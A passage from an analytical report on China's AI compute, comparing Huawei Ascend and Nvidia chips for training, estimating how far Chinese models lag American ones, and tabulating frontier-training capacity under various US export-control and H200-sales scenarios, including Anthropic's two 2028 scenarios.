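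Developers have also used Ascends for post-training, which is usually less demanding. The Shenzhen government says that a cluster of 1,000 chips post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a successful run on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash with only 128 chips.

These runs show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but it takes many more chips than training on Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training performance as an Ascend 910C or 950DT. On paper, the ratio is only three to five. Counting Ascends in H100e therefore overstates their value for training by a factor of roughly two to three. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a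 range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days.

The H200 has no comparable problem. The Institute for Progress found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation, Hopper. The 50% cost premium of H200 clusters over B300 clusters makes training more expensive, but a company that can pay for enough chips can still train a frontier model. The premium will be higher relative to newer Nvidia chips.

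### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, put the American lead at no more than "at least several months". One reason is that frontier training compute grows so fast that even a large gap corresponds to a fairly short time:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the same scale about 17 months later. If that developer needs only a quarter as much compute for the same result, the effective gap is 2.5-fold and the lag is about seven months. The calculation is rough because better algorithms also improve models over time, but it shows that Chinese developers don't need to match the leader's compute to stay close.

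Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways Chinese developers might save compute. One is to invent better methods. DeepSeek has done so several times, but Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster overall, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute. American companies can also adopt any methods that Chinese developers publish.

Chinese developers can also copy American methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. But copying takes time, and American companies keep advancing while others catch up.

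The third is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this helps most and could reduce the compute needed several times over, though probably not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

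Distillation has limits. Developers still need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, so benchmarks could understate the real lag. American companies could also keep their best models private.

Rented chips help by reducing the gap in compute itself. ChinaTalk attributes a third of frontier-training compute to renting, and by the formula above, losing that third would add about three months to the lag. A fourfold saving from distillation would shorten the lag by about ten months. If these numbers are roughly right, access to American models' outputs does more to keep Chinese developers close than access to rented chips does.

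The lag is likely to grow under present controls. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, OpenAI's compute could grow ten- or elevenfold while China's owned stock doubles. If nothing else changed, that would add almost a year to the lag.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the United States acts against smuggling, rented compute and distillation, and tightens controls on chipmaking tools. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the capabilities of that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves these gaps open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

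Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the range is plausible. If compute grows fivefold a year, that range corresponds to a compute gap of 5 to 25 times, assuming Chinese developers save no extra compute through distillation or copying. Tighter export controls could help maintain such a gap, but they wouldn't by themselves stop Chinese developers from learning from American models.

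Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends because they would restrict its Chinese competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs about US-China AI competition. The two scenarios also leave out intermediate outcomes, such as chip controls succeeding while distillation continues.

### What China could train under each regime

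The table shows the share of China's owned compute stock that a single 90-day training run would occupy in the slow case. For comparison, a training run like Grok 4's would have occupied about 14% of xAI's chips at the end of 2025. If a run occupied 14% of China's stock, China could therefore support about one developer like xAI at the frontier, or about two if it occupied 7%.

| Share of China's owned stock for one run, slow case | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
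|---|---|---|---|
| Present controls | 14–17% | 20–26% | 14–27% |
| Tighter tool controls | 14–17% | 20–30% | 22–46% |
| H200 sales at the January cap | 11–14% | 17–22% | 14–25% |
| H200 sales of 2 to 5.5 million | 6–11% | 11–19% | 11–23% |
| HBM breakthrough | | | 9–12% |
| Expanded smuggling | 7–11% | 10–16% | |

These percentages are optimistic, especially where most of the stock consists of Ascends, because they count those chips at their full H100e value.

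Under present controls, one Chinese company could train a frontier-scale model in 2027 in the slow case, but it would need most of the country's best chips and would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. In the fast case, a frontier-scale training run in 2028 would need twice as many chips as the whole country owns. Several companies could still train models on the scale of Kimi K3, which are good enough to compete for many uses.

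Tighter tool controls would change little before 2029. By 2030, a single frontier-scale training run in the slow case could occupy almost half of China's compute, making such a run very unlikely. Cutting off rented chips would limit training sooner. The November rule allows compute equivalent to 760 H100s without a licence. In 90 days, that much compute could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as it took to train R1.

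H200 sales at the January cap would let more companies train models at the scale of 2025's frontier models. A company that received all 75,000 H200s Washington had approved for it could perform 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than Grok 4's training took. If the 890,000 chips that IAPS estimates the cap allows were pooled in one cluster, they would provide more than enough compute for the slow case in 2027 but less than half of what the fast case requires.

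Sales of several million H200s would give China its best chance in 2027. In the slow case, one company could train at the frontier and still have chips left for experiments and serving users. If sales reached the top of the range, a second company could probably do the same. A national project with 2.3 million H200s could train at the frontier even in the fast case, although the chips would cost about $60 billion. Without further sales, this advantage would fade quickly in 2028.

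Expanded smuggling would add a similar amount of compute but help less with the largest training runs, because few buyers could assemble a big enough cluster. It would mainly let companies serve users on smuggled chips and keep their best clusters for training.

An HBM breakthrough would come too late for the training runs of 2027 and 2028. In the slow case, it could give one Chinese company enough chips in 2030 for a frontier-scale run and the necessary experiments, along with a large, continuing supply of the same kind of chip. Whether the company could train a competitive model would then depend heavily on how much Huawei had improved its software and networking.
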